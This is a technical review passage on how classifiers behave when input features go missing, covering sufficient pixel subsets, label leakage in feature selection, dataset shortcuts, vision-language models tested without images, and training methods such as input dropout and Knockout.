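Users of these models can also take the simpler approach of deleting the lost column from the labelled rows and running the model again, because the network learns from those rows at the moment of prediction. This in effect gives them a reduced-feature model without retraining, which was the main obstacle in Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's study. It requires access to the labelled rows and a way to detect the loss. Perciballi and colleagues' test always keeps every column in the labelled rows, so their results measure accuracy when nobody responds to the loss.

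### Columns lost in practice

All these experiments delete columns from complete data. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no dataset existed specifically for studying lost columns. As a first step, they grouped the columns of the heart-disease data by the equipment that produces them. One group of test patients lacks the two columns that come from an electrocardiogram, and another lacks the two that come from an exercise test. This is closer to what a clinic would see than deleting four random columns, though the patients in fact had all the measurements. In a real clinic, patients who skip an exercise test may be the ones too ill to take it.

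Among the studies described so far, the closest to field evidence is Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's test on four business datasets with naturally missing values. The choice of method mattered less there than it did under deliberate deletion. But the missing values were scattered and also occurred in the training data, which is an easier case than losing an entire column after training.

The average accuracy over random deletions is also a poor predictor of accuracy when a particular column is missing. With one of the eight electricity columns missing, LightGBM scored 76.1% on average, 7.7 points below its accuracy with all columns present. It scored 48.0% without the column most correlated with the label and 63.3% without the least correlated one. The average over the other six deletions must therefore be about 82.9%, less than a point below the accuracy with all columns. Because two columns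 account for nearly all of the average loss, an operator who knows which instruments supply them can predict the effect of a failure far better than by relying on the benchmark's average.

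## What it means when accuracy survives the loss of most of the input

Unlike LightGBM on the electricity data, some image classifiers stay almost as accurate when 90% or 95% of the pixels are removed. This may be harmless redundancy, where the remaining pixels repeat the information in the deleted ones. The classifier may also be using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is not the evidence the task is meant to test. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. Deleting most of the skin from such a photograph might not change the prediction, but the classifier would be useless in a clinic that puts a ruler next to every mole.

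### Finding a sufficient subset

A sufficient subset is a small set of features that alone keeps the model's confidence in its prediction above a chosen threshold. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $c$, and let $x_S$ be the input with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced. Then $S$ is sufficient at threshold $\tau$ if

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau.$$

Carter and colleagues replace deleted pixels with the mean value over all images. They find the subsets by backward selection. Starting from the complete image, the procedure masks each remaining pixel in turn, measures the model's confidence, and permanently deletes the pixel whose removal lowers confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, then restores them in reverse order of deletion until the confidence reaches the threshold.

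A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about half a million runs of the network. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion. For ImageNet images, Carter and colleagues use the gradient to estimate the effect of masking each pixel in one calculation, and delete 100 pixels per step. The resulting subsets still meet the threshold but may be larger than necessary.

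One input can have several sufficient subsets. In the three-feature example with log-odds weights, an input with all three features at +1 gives a confidence of 99.3%. Feature 1 alone gives 90%, and features 2 and 3 together give 94.1%. At a threshold of 90%, both sets are sufficient although they share no features, and backward selection returns only the first. So a sufficient feature is not always necessary, as Breiman's experiments also showed.

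### Keeping 5% or 10% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection in each CIFAR-10 image (about 51 pixels), and the last 10% in each ImageNet image. They tested the original networks on these pixels alone, then trained new networks on the same pixels. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

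| Network | All pixels | Selected pixels | Random pixels | Retrained, selected pixels | Retrained, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

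With random pixels, the original networks did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, a known failure of convolutional networks on images with many blank pixels. The CIFAR-10 networks lost almost no accuracy with selected pixels and were slightly more confident than on complete images.

The last column measures redundancy, since random masks can't leak the label. A new Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy from a random tenth of each photograph, so most of the information needed for this task is repeated across the image. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, a random twentieth of each image gives only 50% to 54% accuracy, so this redundancy can't explain why the selected pixels work so well there.

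Four people also classified 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. People classify about 94% of complete images correctly, and guessing gives 10%. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for a network's confidence about an image region that contains nothing meaningful to a person. The participants had seen no training images, so practice might have helped them. The test also doesn't establish that the pixels lay outside the object, because 5% of an image is only 51 pixels, and a frog may be unrecognizable from 51 scattered pixels of its body.

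The ImageNet examples are more telling. The sufficient subset for a pizza consisted mostly of the plate's outline and the table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the subsets were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. The border pattern is weaker evidence than the individual examples, because the search method affects where the selected pixels are. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also produced subsets near the edges, while the exhaustive search did not. One network's subsets were concentrated at the bottom border only because of how the software broke ties, and they moved to the centre when it broke ties at random.

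Overconfidence isn't the main reason the subsets are so small. When Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely, the average subset needed for 99% confidence grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. Misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified images, even though the networks were less confident about them, which should have made the subsets larger.

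### Whether the choice of pixels gives away the answer

The selected pixels work mainly for the network that selected them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different random starting weights, scored 25.8% on them, a ResNet20 29.2%, and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different rules fit the training data and that each network learns its own. Consistent with this, an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, needs a larger subset than any of its members.

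New networks trained on another network's pixel subsets did much better. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels contain real patterns in the data that any architecture can use, but their figures suggest another explanation.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | Network trained on those pixels | Its usual accuracy on full images | Accuracy on the selected pixels |
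|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | ResNet18 | 95.17% | 92.53% |
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | ResNet20 | 92.52% | 94.88% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | VGG16 | 93.69% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.05% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet18 | 95.17% | 92.57% |

In five of the six rows, the accuracy of the network trained on the selected pixels is closer to that of the network that selected them than to its own usual accuracy on full images. ResNet20 even does better with 5% of each image than it usually does with the whole image. The choice of pixels can add information about the object, because ResNet18 saw the whole image when it ranked them and backward selection kept those that favoured its prediction. The new network may only have had to learn to recover that prediction.

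In the three-feature example, suppose backward selection with the log-odds weights keeps two features. If feature 1 agrees with at least one of the others, the search keeps feature 1 and one that agrees with it. If features 2 and 3 both contradict feature 1, they outweigh it, and the search deletes feature 1. The prediction never changes, so accuracy stays at 92.8%, but a classifier that always used the same pair could reach at most 90%. The extra 2.8 points come from the deleted feature, because its value influenced which pair the search kept.

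*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal test for this. A selection method leaks the label if knowing what it selected changes the probability of the label:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{kept}}) \ne p(y \mid x_{\text{kept}},\ \text{this selection was made}).$$

If features 2 and 3 are both −1, the label is negative with probability 94%. But if backward selection kept exactly this pair, feature 1 must have been +1, which lowers the probability to 64%. Feature 1 was evidence against the prediction, so deleting it makes the prediction look much more reliable than it is.

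The same can happen when software highlights part of a medical record. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give the example of a discharge note containing the words "denies chest pain". An explanation that selects words in favour of readmission might drop "denies" and so raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. They prove that features selected to support the true label can predict it better than the full input does. Features selected to support the model's predicted label, as in Carter and colleagues' work, can't outperform the full input on average, but they can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases.

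Inception v3's results on the selected pixels fit this account. Its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, but the share of photographs for which the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes fell by 10.1 points, from 93.5% to 83.4%. The selection kept evidence for the network's first choice but discarded much of the evidence for the alternatives.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train one network to select features and a second to classify from them. In an extreme case, one such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The first network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected. This code is easy to learn because there are 784 positions and only ten digits.

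Their remedy is EVAL-X, a classifier trained on inputs in which each feature is masked at random with probability one half. This trains it to handle missing features without exposing it to the selector's choices, so it can't have learned how those choices encode the label. Given only the single pixel L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. REAL-X, a selection method designed to avoid the problem, scored 93.8% with its own classifier and 86.7% with EVAL-X. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own classifier to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists who ranked four methods on 50 X-rays almost always put REAL-X's selections first.

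EVAL-X also has a weakness with very small subsets. It is trained on images in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each pixel, which leaves about 392 of 784, so an image with only one pixel left is out of distribution for it. For Carter and colleagues' images, a better evaluator would be a network trained on random 5% subsets of the pixels and tested on the selected subsets.

The objection limits only one of Carter and colleagues' conclusions. Their finding that the original networks confidently classified the selected pixels still holds, because those networks never trained on masked images and had no code to learn. But the accuracy of the retrained networks is much weaker evidence that the same few pixels hold a reliable pattern in the dataset.

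### Removing the evidence itself

A more direct test for shortcuts removes the part of the input that ought to matter, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each scan and trained a classifier on the outer part. It detected COVID-19 about as well as classifiers whose input included the lungs. Images of COVID-19 patients and of other people often came from different collections, so a network could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

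Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They trained networks on skin images from which all information about the lesion had been removed, and the networks still did better than a published benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. No doctor could diagnose melanoma from the surrounding skin, so the networks must have used patterns that came from how the images were made or chosen.

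Language datasets can have the same flaw. In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Without the premise, a model should do no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone, and it was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another. The people who wrote the hypotheses had used words that hinted at the label, such as "nobody" or "never" when asked for a contradiction.

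Researchers can also search for subsets of words that are sufficient to produce the same answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Questions about a passage of text shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3 on average. In one case, the model gave the same answer with more confidence when the question was reduced to the single word "did". The model still had the passage, so it may have been giving the most likely answer to any question about that passage.

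The experiments with X-rays, skin images and hypotheses all trained new models on the partial inputs. They therefore reveal a shortcut in the dataset, but a model trained on complete inputs may not use it. Checking whether it does requires changing the evidence in that model's inputs. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet by pasting objects onto the backgrounds of other photographs. Networks could predict the class from the background alone more often than by chance. With the most misleading backgrounds, they misclassified up to about 88% of the images whose objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

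A mask that covers only an object's pixels leaves its silhouette, like the bird-shaped holes in remove-and-retrain. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared such masks with a method that also hides the outline from the network's inner layers. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with a black or grey mask than with this method. A rectangular mask hides the outline, but it also covers some of the surroundings and may look like a box or a crate. High accuracy after removal therefore proves a background shortcut only if the shape of the hole doesn't reveal the class.

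### When a few features are enough

In other settings, needing little of the input is an advantage. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. In *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, Tran and Fioretto (2023) ask how many features a person has to disclose to a trained classifier. They count the disclosed features as enough if the hidden ones would almost certainly not change the prediction. In their experiments, some people could disclose as little as 10% of their information without any loss of accuracy.

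With equal weights in the three-feature example, each person first discloses features 1 and 2. For 74% of people, these agree, so feature 3 cannot change the majority vote. The other 26% also have to disclose feature 3. On average, people disclose 2.26 features, and accuracy stays at 92.8%.

Backward selection checks the prediction with a single replacement value for each deleted feature, while data minimisation considers all the values that a hidden feature could plausibly take. Data minimisation also chooses the next feature using only those already disclosed, so the choice can't reveal anything about the hidden ones. If it finds a small sufficient set, the remaining features really are redundant for that classifier, but this doesn't mean the classifier is good. For example, a classifier that based its diagnosis only on whether the picture contained a ruler would also need just one feature.

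Separating redundancy from shortcuts therefore requires more than one control. Retraining on randomly masked inputs measures how much information is repeated, but a random tenth of a photograph still shows both the cow, which is the intended evidence, and the grass, which is the shortcut. Retraining without the intended evidence tests whether the dataset contains a shortcut. To find out whether a given model uses it, the tester has to change the intended evidence so that the correct answer changes too, or use data from a source where the shortcut no longer works.

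### Vision-language models

The dispute now includes vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When they removed a random 75% of the image tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them present.

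These tokens had already passed through the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers and mixes information between patches. A remaining token may therefore carry information about parts of the image whose own tokens were removed. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that altering the image itself gave qualitatively similar results. The size of the effect was quite different, however. With 75% of the image area blacked out, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 76–81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18 percentage points. Redundancy created by the encoder probably explains much of the apparent robustness to lost tokens.

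With no image, the seven models scored 50% to 57% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, so they did need the image. To find out which parts of it they used, Lan and colleagues took pictures that contained the object named in the question, altered that object, and recorded how often the models said it was there.

| Picture | Range of "yes" answers across models |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93–99% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
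| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with an unrelated one | 27–63% |

The first mask leaves the object's silhouette visible, which may explain many of the "yes" answers. Even with a rectangular mask, "yes" can be a sensible inference, since a black box beside a computer screen may well hide a keyboard. The replacement test is stronger because the correct answer becomes "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did so 27% of the time. A generative model edited these pictures. If it removed every instance of the object, the results suggest that the models often inferred the object from the rest of the scene.

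Accuracy does not capture all of the models' response to these changes. Lan and colleagues also measured the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". This difference shrank whenever they masked or replaced the object, including in many cases where the answer stayed the same. So the models did use the object, but the scene alone was often enough to keep the answer at "yes".

### Answering without the image

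Removing the image is the simplest control, but its results depend heavily on the benchmark. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each question to two options. Twenty models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them, so few of these questions can be answered from the text alone. Kang and colleagues also compared the models' errors with people's, and found the same overall pattern on the questions each model got wrong without the image.

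Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, got a very different result with 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. Yuan and colleagues then removed yes/no questions with average accuracy above 80% and other questions with average accuracy above 50%, a total of 9,465 questions (40.7%). Average accuracy without the image was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

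The two studies are compatible. Kang and colleagues chose benchmarks about relations, small details and other things that can be determined only from the image, while many of the questions in Yuan and colleagues' collection test knowledge that a language model already has. In other questions in that collection, the wording or the options suggest the answer. The 50% limit may also remove some questions that need the image, if the five models tend to pick the same option and it happens to be correct.

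A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, but such questions make the score a poor measure of vision. Yuan and colleagues removed them, along with questions that were too easy or faulty. On the 7,262 questions that remained, the models' average score was 20.3% lower, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

A model can also get a respectable score by giving the same answer every time. Three vision-language models were asked how many floors were visible in objects built from blocks. Without the images, they always answered "3" and were right in 43% of cases. One model scored 100% without images on a question about the objects' volume, where the correct answer was always the middle of five options. As with the tabular data, the fair baseline is the best constant answer or position, not random guessing.

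A model is less likely to answer correctly without the input when it must write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what pictures and videos imply, such as why a person stops running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up supporting details.

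A model can need an image without needing all of its detail. When Kang and colleagues reduced the image resolution so that Qwen2.5-7B received 16 visual tokens instead of 1,280, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. People showed a similar pattern, scoring 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, and 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. A glimpse conveys the general scene, which is enough to answer many questions without relying on a shortcut.

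### Whether models say that evidence is missing

Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option, so that a model could abstain instead of guessing when it had lost the relevant evidence. With 75% of the image blacked out, no model chose it more than 9% of the time. When they mixed the image with 75% noise, Gemma-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-32B 81%, but the other five rarely did. With no image at all, Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B never chose it. The models' use of "unknown" seems to depend more on how strange a picture looks than on how much evidence is missing.

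He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, using ordinary, unedited photographs. Half of the questions could not be answered from the picture. When simply asked the questions, eight open models declined to answer an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%.

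Asking first also led the commercial models to reject about 32% of the answerable questions, although they had attempted 98% of them when answering directly. In a hospital or a car, the better approach depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

Tests of abstention can contain shortcuts too. An earlier benchmark made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. He and Chen found that a small classifier could identify the pictures paired with unanswerable questions more than 99% of the time without reading the questions. A model could score well on that benchmark by learning to decline when cells are blank, and still answer confidently when an ordinary photograph lacks the information needed to answer the question.

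## Whether training with missing inputs makes classifiers robust

Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks could classify photographs with nine-tenths of their pixels replaced, while the original ResNet-50 could not. Developers can prepare a classifier in the same way by deleting features at random during training. Researchers disagree about how well this protects a classifier when features go missing in a different pattern than in training, and about how much it lowers accuracy on complete inputs.

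### Input dropout

The simplest method is input dropout. Each time the training software uses a complete example, it draws a new random mask that deletes each feature with probability $q$, and it fills the gaps with replacement values. It then compares the classifier's output with the true label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, only features that are really missing get replacement values. Ordinary dropout randomly deletes units inside a neural network in the same way.

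The deletion rate $q$ determines how often the classifier trains on each pattern of missing features. With 20 features and $q = 0.1$, about 12% of the training inputs are complete. With $q = 0.5$, only about one in a million is, so the classifier almost never trains on complete inputs, which are what it will usually receive. Developers can avoid this by leaving a fixed share of the training inputs intact.

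### Averaging over every deletion

Each random mask is only one sample, so the classifier needs many altered copies of each example. For some simple models, *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) instead calculates the average loss over all possible masks directly. This is equivalent to training on infinitely many copies.

The calculation is easiest for a linear model with squared error. Suppose that each feature becomes 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise becomes $x_j/(1-q)$. This scaling keeps its average at $x_j$, and its variance is $\frac{q}{1-q}x_j^2$. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Because the deletions are independent, the variances of the separate terms $w_j\tilde{x}_j$ add up:

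$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\tilde{x} - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,x_j^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the complete input, and the second is a penalty on large contributions from single features. Summing over all training examples and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights in one step:

$$w^{*} = \Big(\sum_n x_n x_n^{\top} + \frac{q}{1-q}\,S\Big)^{-1}\sum_n y_n x_n ,$$

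where $S$ keeps only the diagonal of $\sum_n x_n x_n^{\top}$. (The longer paper, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, prints $q(1-q)$ in this formula, but its own variances imply $q/(1-q)$.)

The penalty spreads weight because it squares each contribution. Suppose two columns are copies of each other and their weights must sum to 1. Putting all the weight on one column gives a penalty proportional to $1^2 = 1$, while splitting it equally gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. With ten copies, an equal split reduces the penalty to a tenth, and the model loses only a tenth of the signal when one copy is missing.

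In the three-feature example, ordinary squared error gives weights of about (0.57, 0.24, 0.24). As with (3,1,1), the prediction always matches feature 1, so it is right 90% of the time on complete inputs. Training with a deletion rate of $q = 0.5$ changes the weights to (0.31, 0.19, 0.19). Features 2 and 3 together now outweigh feature 1, which raises accuracy on complete inputs to 92.8%, the best possible. When missing features are set to zero, any deletion rate above one in six, including this one, gives weights that make the best prediction for every pattern of missing features.

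For classification, van der Maaten and colleagues also use the logistic loss. Its average over all masks has no exact formula, so they minimise an upper bound,

$$\log\Big(1 + \prod_j \big[\,q + (1-q)\,e^{-y\,w_j x_j}\big]\Big).$$

Each factor in the product averages the case where the feature is missing, which contributes a factor of 1, and the case where the feature is intact. Computing the gradient takes about ten times as long as for the ordinary logistic loss, but training time still grows linearly with the number of examples.

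The method also improved accuracy on complete test data in most of the experiments. Van der Maaten and colleagues found that it reduced errors on five of six text-classification tasks. On Amazon product reviews, the largest reduction was 22%. Deletion rates of 80% to 90% worked best there, and errors rose sharply above 90%. The researchers suggest that few of the words in a review express an opinion, so heavy deletion makes the classifier less sensitive to irrelevant words. On CIFAR-10, with features computed from small image patches, the error of the logistic classifier fell from 32.5% to 29.4%. For simple models with thousands of features, training with deletions often reduces overfitting enough to outweigh any accuracy lost by deleting features.

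### Average-case against worst-case training

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP, which trains against the most harmful deletions, only with an SVM that was not designed to handle missing features. Van der Maaten and colleagues compared it with classifiers trained to handle random deletions. They trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits and set between 0% and 90% of the pixels in the test images to zero at random.

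With half the pixels deleted, averaging over deletions reduced errors by 40% for squared loss, 47% for exponential loss and 60% for logistic loss, each compared with the same loss without averaging. The logistic version made fewer errors than FDROP at every deletion rate. The squared and exponential versions made fewer errors than FDROP only when many pixels were missing.

This comparison changes the loss as well as the type of deletion, since FDROP uses the hinge loss and prepares for worst-case deletions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, also used the hinge loss but averaged it over random deletions. That average has no exact formula either, so they minimised an upper bound by solving a series of reweighted squared-error problems. Their classifier beat both the ordinary SVM and FDROP when more than 10% of the pixels were missing. It also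 beat van der Maaten and colleagues' classifiers, most clearly above 50%. In this test, therefore, the advantage over FDROP comes from preparing for average rather than worst-case deletions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, added a hidden layer to the model, and training with deletions still helped when more than 20% of the pixels were missing.

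These results support the criticism that worst-case training is too pessimistic for random faults. The tests deleted pixels at random, so they don't show which method is better against an opponent. In the three-feature example, training with $q = 0.5$ produces weights that make the same predictions as the log-odds weights, which do worse than equal weights against an opponent.

The researchers tuned every method separately for each deletion rate, as Globerson and Roweis did in their own tests, so the curves do not measure how well a single setting would work for all rates.

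### Images with most of the pixels missing

Neural networks can learn to classify very sparse images, though less accurately than complete ones. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random values deleted, drawing a new mask for each image in every pass through the data. A 110-layer ResNet scored 93.9% when trained and tested on complete images. When trained and tested with 90% of the values missing, it scored 81.1%, while networks with 56 and 20 layers scored 79.4% and 75.2%. On German traffic signs, the same deletion rate lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

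Each network was trained for the deletion rate it was tested on, so these scores estimate the retrained ceiling. They are much higher than the 50% to 54% that Carter and colleagues' retrained networks reached on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, partly because more of the image remained. Hosseini and colleagues also mask the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, so with 90% of the values missing, about 27% of pixels still keep at least one of these values.

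Varying the deletion rate during training worked better than matching it to the rate used in the test. A network trained with rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100% scored 83.0% on images with 90% of their values missing, about 2 points more than a network trained only at that rate. Images with more of their pixels may be easier to learn from, and what the network learns from them may carry over to images with most of their pixels missing.

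The filters in the networks' first layers may help explain how this works. When Hosseini and colleagues trained a network only on sparse images, its filters put nearly all their weight on the central pixel, since the neighbouring pixels were usually missing. Training with varied rates produced a mix of these filters and ones like those in an ordinary network. They also trained a network to classify sparse images correctly but to give every class the same probability when the image was complete. It still scored 78.9% on sparse images. High accuracy on sparse images therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on complete ones, so developers have to measure both.

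### A replacement value outside the normal range

Zero is a natural replacement for a missing value in a linear model because it removes the feature's term from the sum. A neural network can learn any response to zero, so it may treat a missing value as a real zero. In *Knockout*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend a replacement value that the feature never takes.

The missing-data theorems include the condition that a filled-in value should reveal that the original was missing. Suppose training replaces half the values of feature 1, and a network sees only that feature. If the replacement is +1, the network can't tell real +1s from filled-in ones, so its best prediction is a 63% probability of a positive label for every +1. A replacement of −10, for example, meets the condition and lets the network learn the correct probabilities, 90% for a real +1 and 50% for a missing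 value.

Knockout trains one network to minimise the expected loss over all missingness patterns:

$$\sum_{m} p(m)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(Y,\ f(\tilde{x}_m)\big)\big],$$

where $p(m)$ is the share of training inputs that get mask $m$, $\tilde{x}_m$ is the altered input and $\ell$ is the loss. With a standard loss such as cross-entropy, the minimum for each pattern is the true probability $\Pr(Y \mid X_o)$ given the features that remain. A large enough network with enough data can reach all these minima at once, and so does the work of a separate reduced-feature model for every pattern. A smaller network has to compromise, and the patterns with the largest $p(m)$ then count most.

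The random masks do not depend on the features or the label, so the network learns nothing from the fact that a value is missing. That is appropriate for a failed sensor, but it discards evidence when a value is missing because a doctor chose not to order a test. Nguyen and colleagues use a second replacement value for gaps that were already in the training data and may be informative. In data on patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, they used 10 for values that Knockout deleted and −10 for those missing from the records.

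The next table gives error rates from a simulation with two continuous features. "Mean replacement" uses the same training method as Knockout but replaces deleted values with the feature's mean.

| Features available | Trained on complete data | Mean replacement | Knockout | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.03% | 2.10% | 0.07% | – |
| Feature 1 only | 39.7% | 35.5% | 25.6% | 25.3% |
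| Feature 2 only | 40.0% | 37.3% | 25.6% | 26.0% |

Knockout almost matched the separate models and reduced performance on complete inputs by 0.04 points. Mean replacement reduced it by 2 points and recovered only a small part of the loss from missing inputs, so most of Knockout's success in this simulation came from its replacement value.

The advice is different for images. Nguyen and colleagues scaled pixel brightness to between 0 and 1 and compared three replacements for a missing brain scan. The mean image worked best, followed by an image of zeros and then an image filled with −1, although only −1 lies outside the range. They suggest that extreme values in so many pixels at once make training unstable. The mean image also reliably indicates that a scan is missing, because hardly any real scan is close to it in every pixel, whereas values in a single column are often near the column's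 mean.

### Losing a whole type of input

A classifier can lose a whole type of input, or modality, at once. A video may arrive without its soundtrack, or a car's camera may fail while its radar still works. Deleting features independently during training prepares a classifier poorly for such failures. If a camera supplies 1,000 numbers and each is deleted with probability one half, the chance that all of them are deleted together is practically zero. Modality dropout instead deletes all of a modality's features together during training.

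Nguyen and colleagues tested this difference on the task of identifying a city tree's genus from an aerial photograph and a street-level one. A fixed network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a small classifier predicted the genus from both lists. During training, they deleted either whole lists or single numbers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of trees of a genus that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that genus that are right. A perfect score is 1.

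| City and photographs available | Trained on complete data | Single numbers deleted | Whole lists deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, both | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Columbus, aerial only | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Columbus, street only | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| Buffalo, both | 0.368 | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Buffalo, aerial only | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| Buffalo, street only | 0.297 | 0.241 | 0.354 |

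In Buffalo, deleting single numbers during training made the classifier worse in all three situations, including when an entire photograph was missing. Deleting whole lists helped considerably when only the street photograph was available and made little difference when only the aerial one was. On complete inputs, deleting whole lists lowered performance by about 0.01 in Buffalo and raised it by about as much in Columbus, but both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

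On brain-tumour scans with four kinds of magnetic resonance image, training with Knockout produced better tumour outlines than ordinary training for every combination of missing images. The two methods did equally well when all four images were present.

Nguyen and colleagues leave a comparison with models trained for specific missingness patterns to future work, but their prostate-cancer experiment already includes part of one. The experiment uses three kinds of scan (T2, ADC and DWI). One baseline trains a separate classifier for each kind and averages the predictions for whichever scans are available. When only one kind is available, this baseline is a reduced-feature model.

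| Scans available | Separate models, AUC | Trained on complete data, AUC | Knockout, AUC | Trained on complete data, F1 | Knockout, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.432 | 0.639 |
| ADC | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.730 | 0.687 | 0.601 |
| DWI | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| T2 and DWI | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.744 | 0.510 | 0.667 |
| T2 and ADC | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.753 | 0.652 | 0.649 |
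| ADC and DWI | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.706 | 0.677 |
| All three | 0.766 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

(AUC is the area under the ROC curve.)

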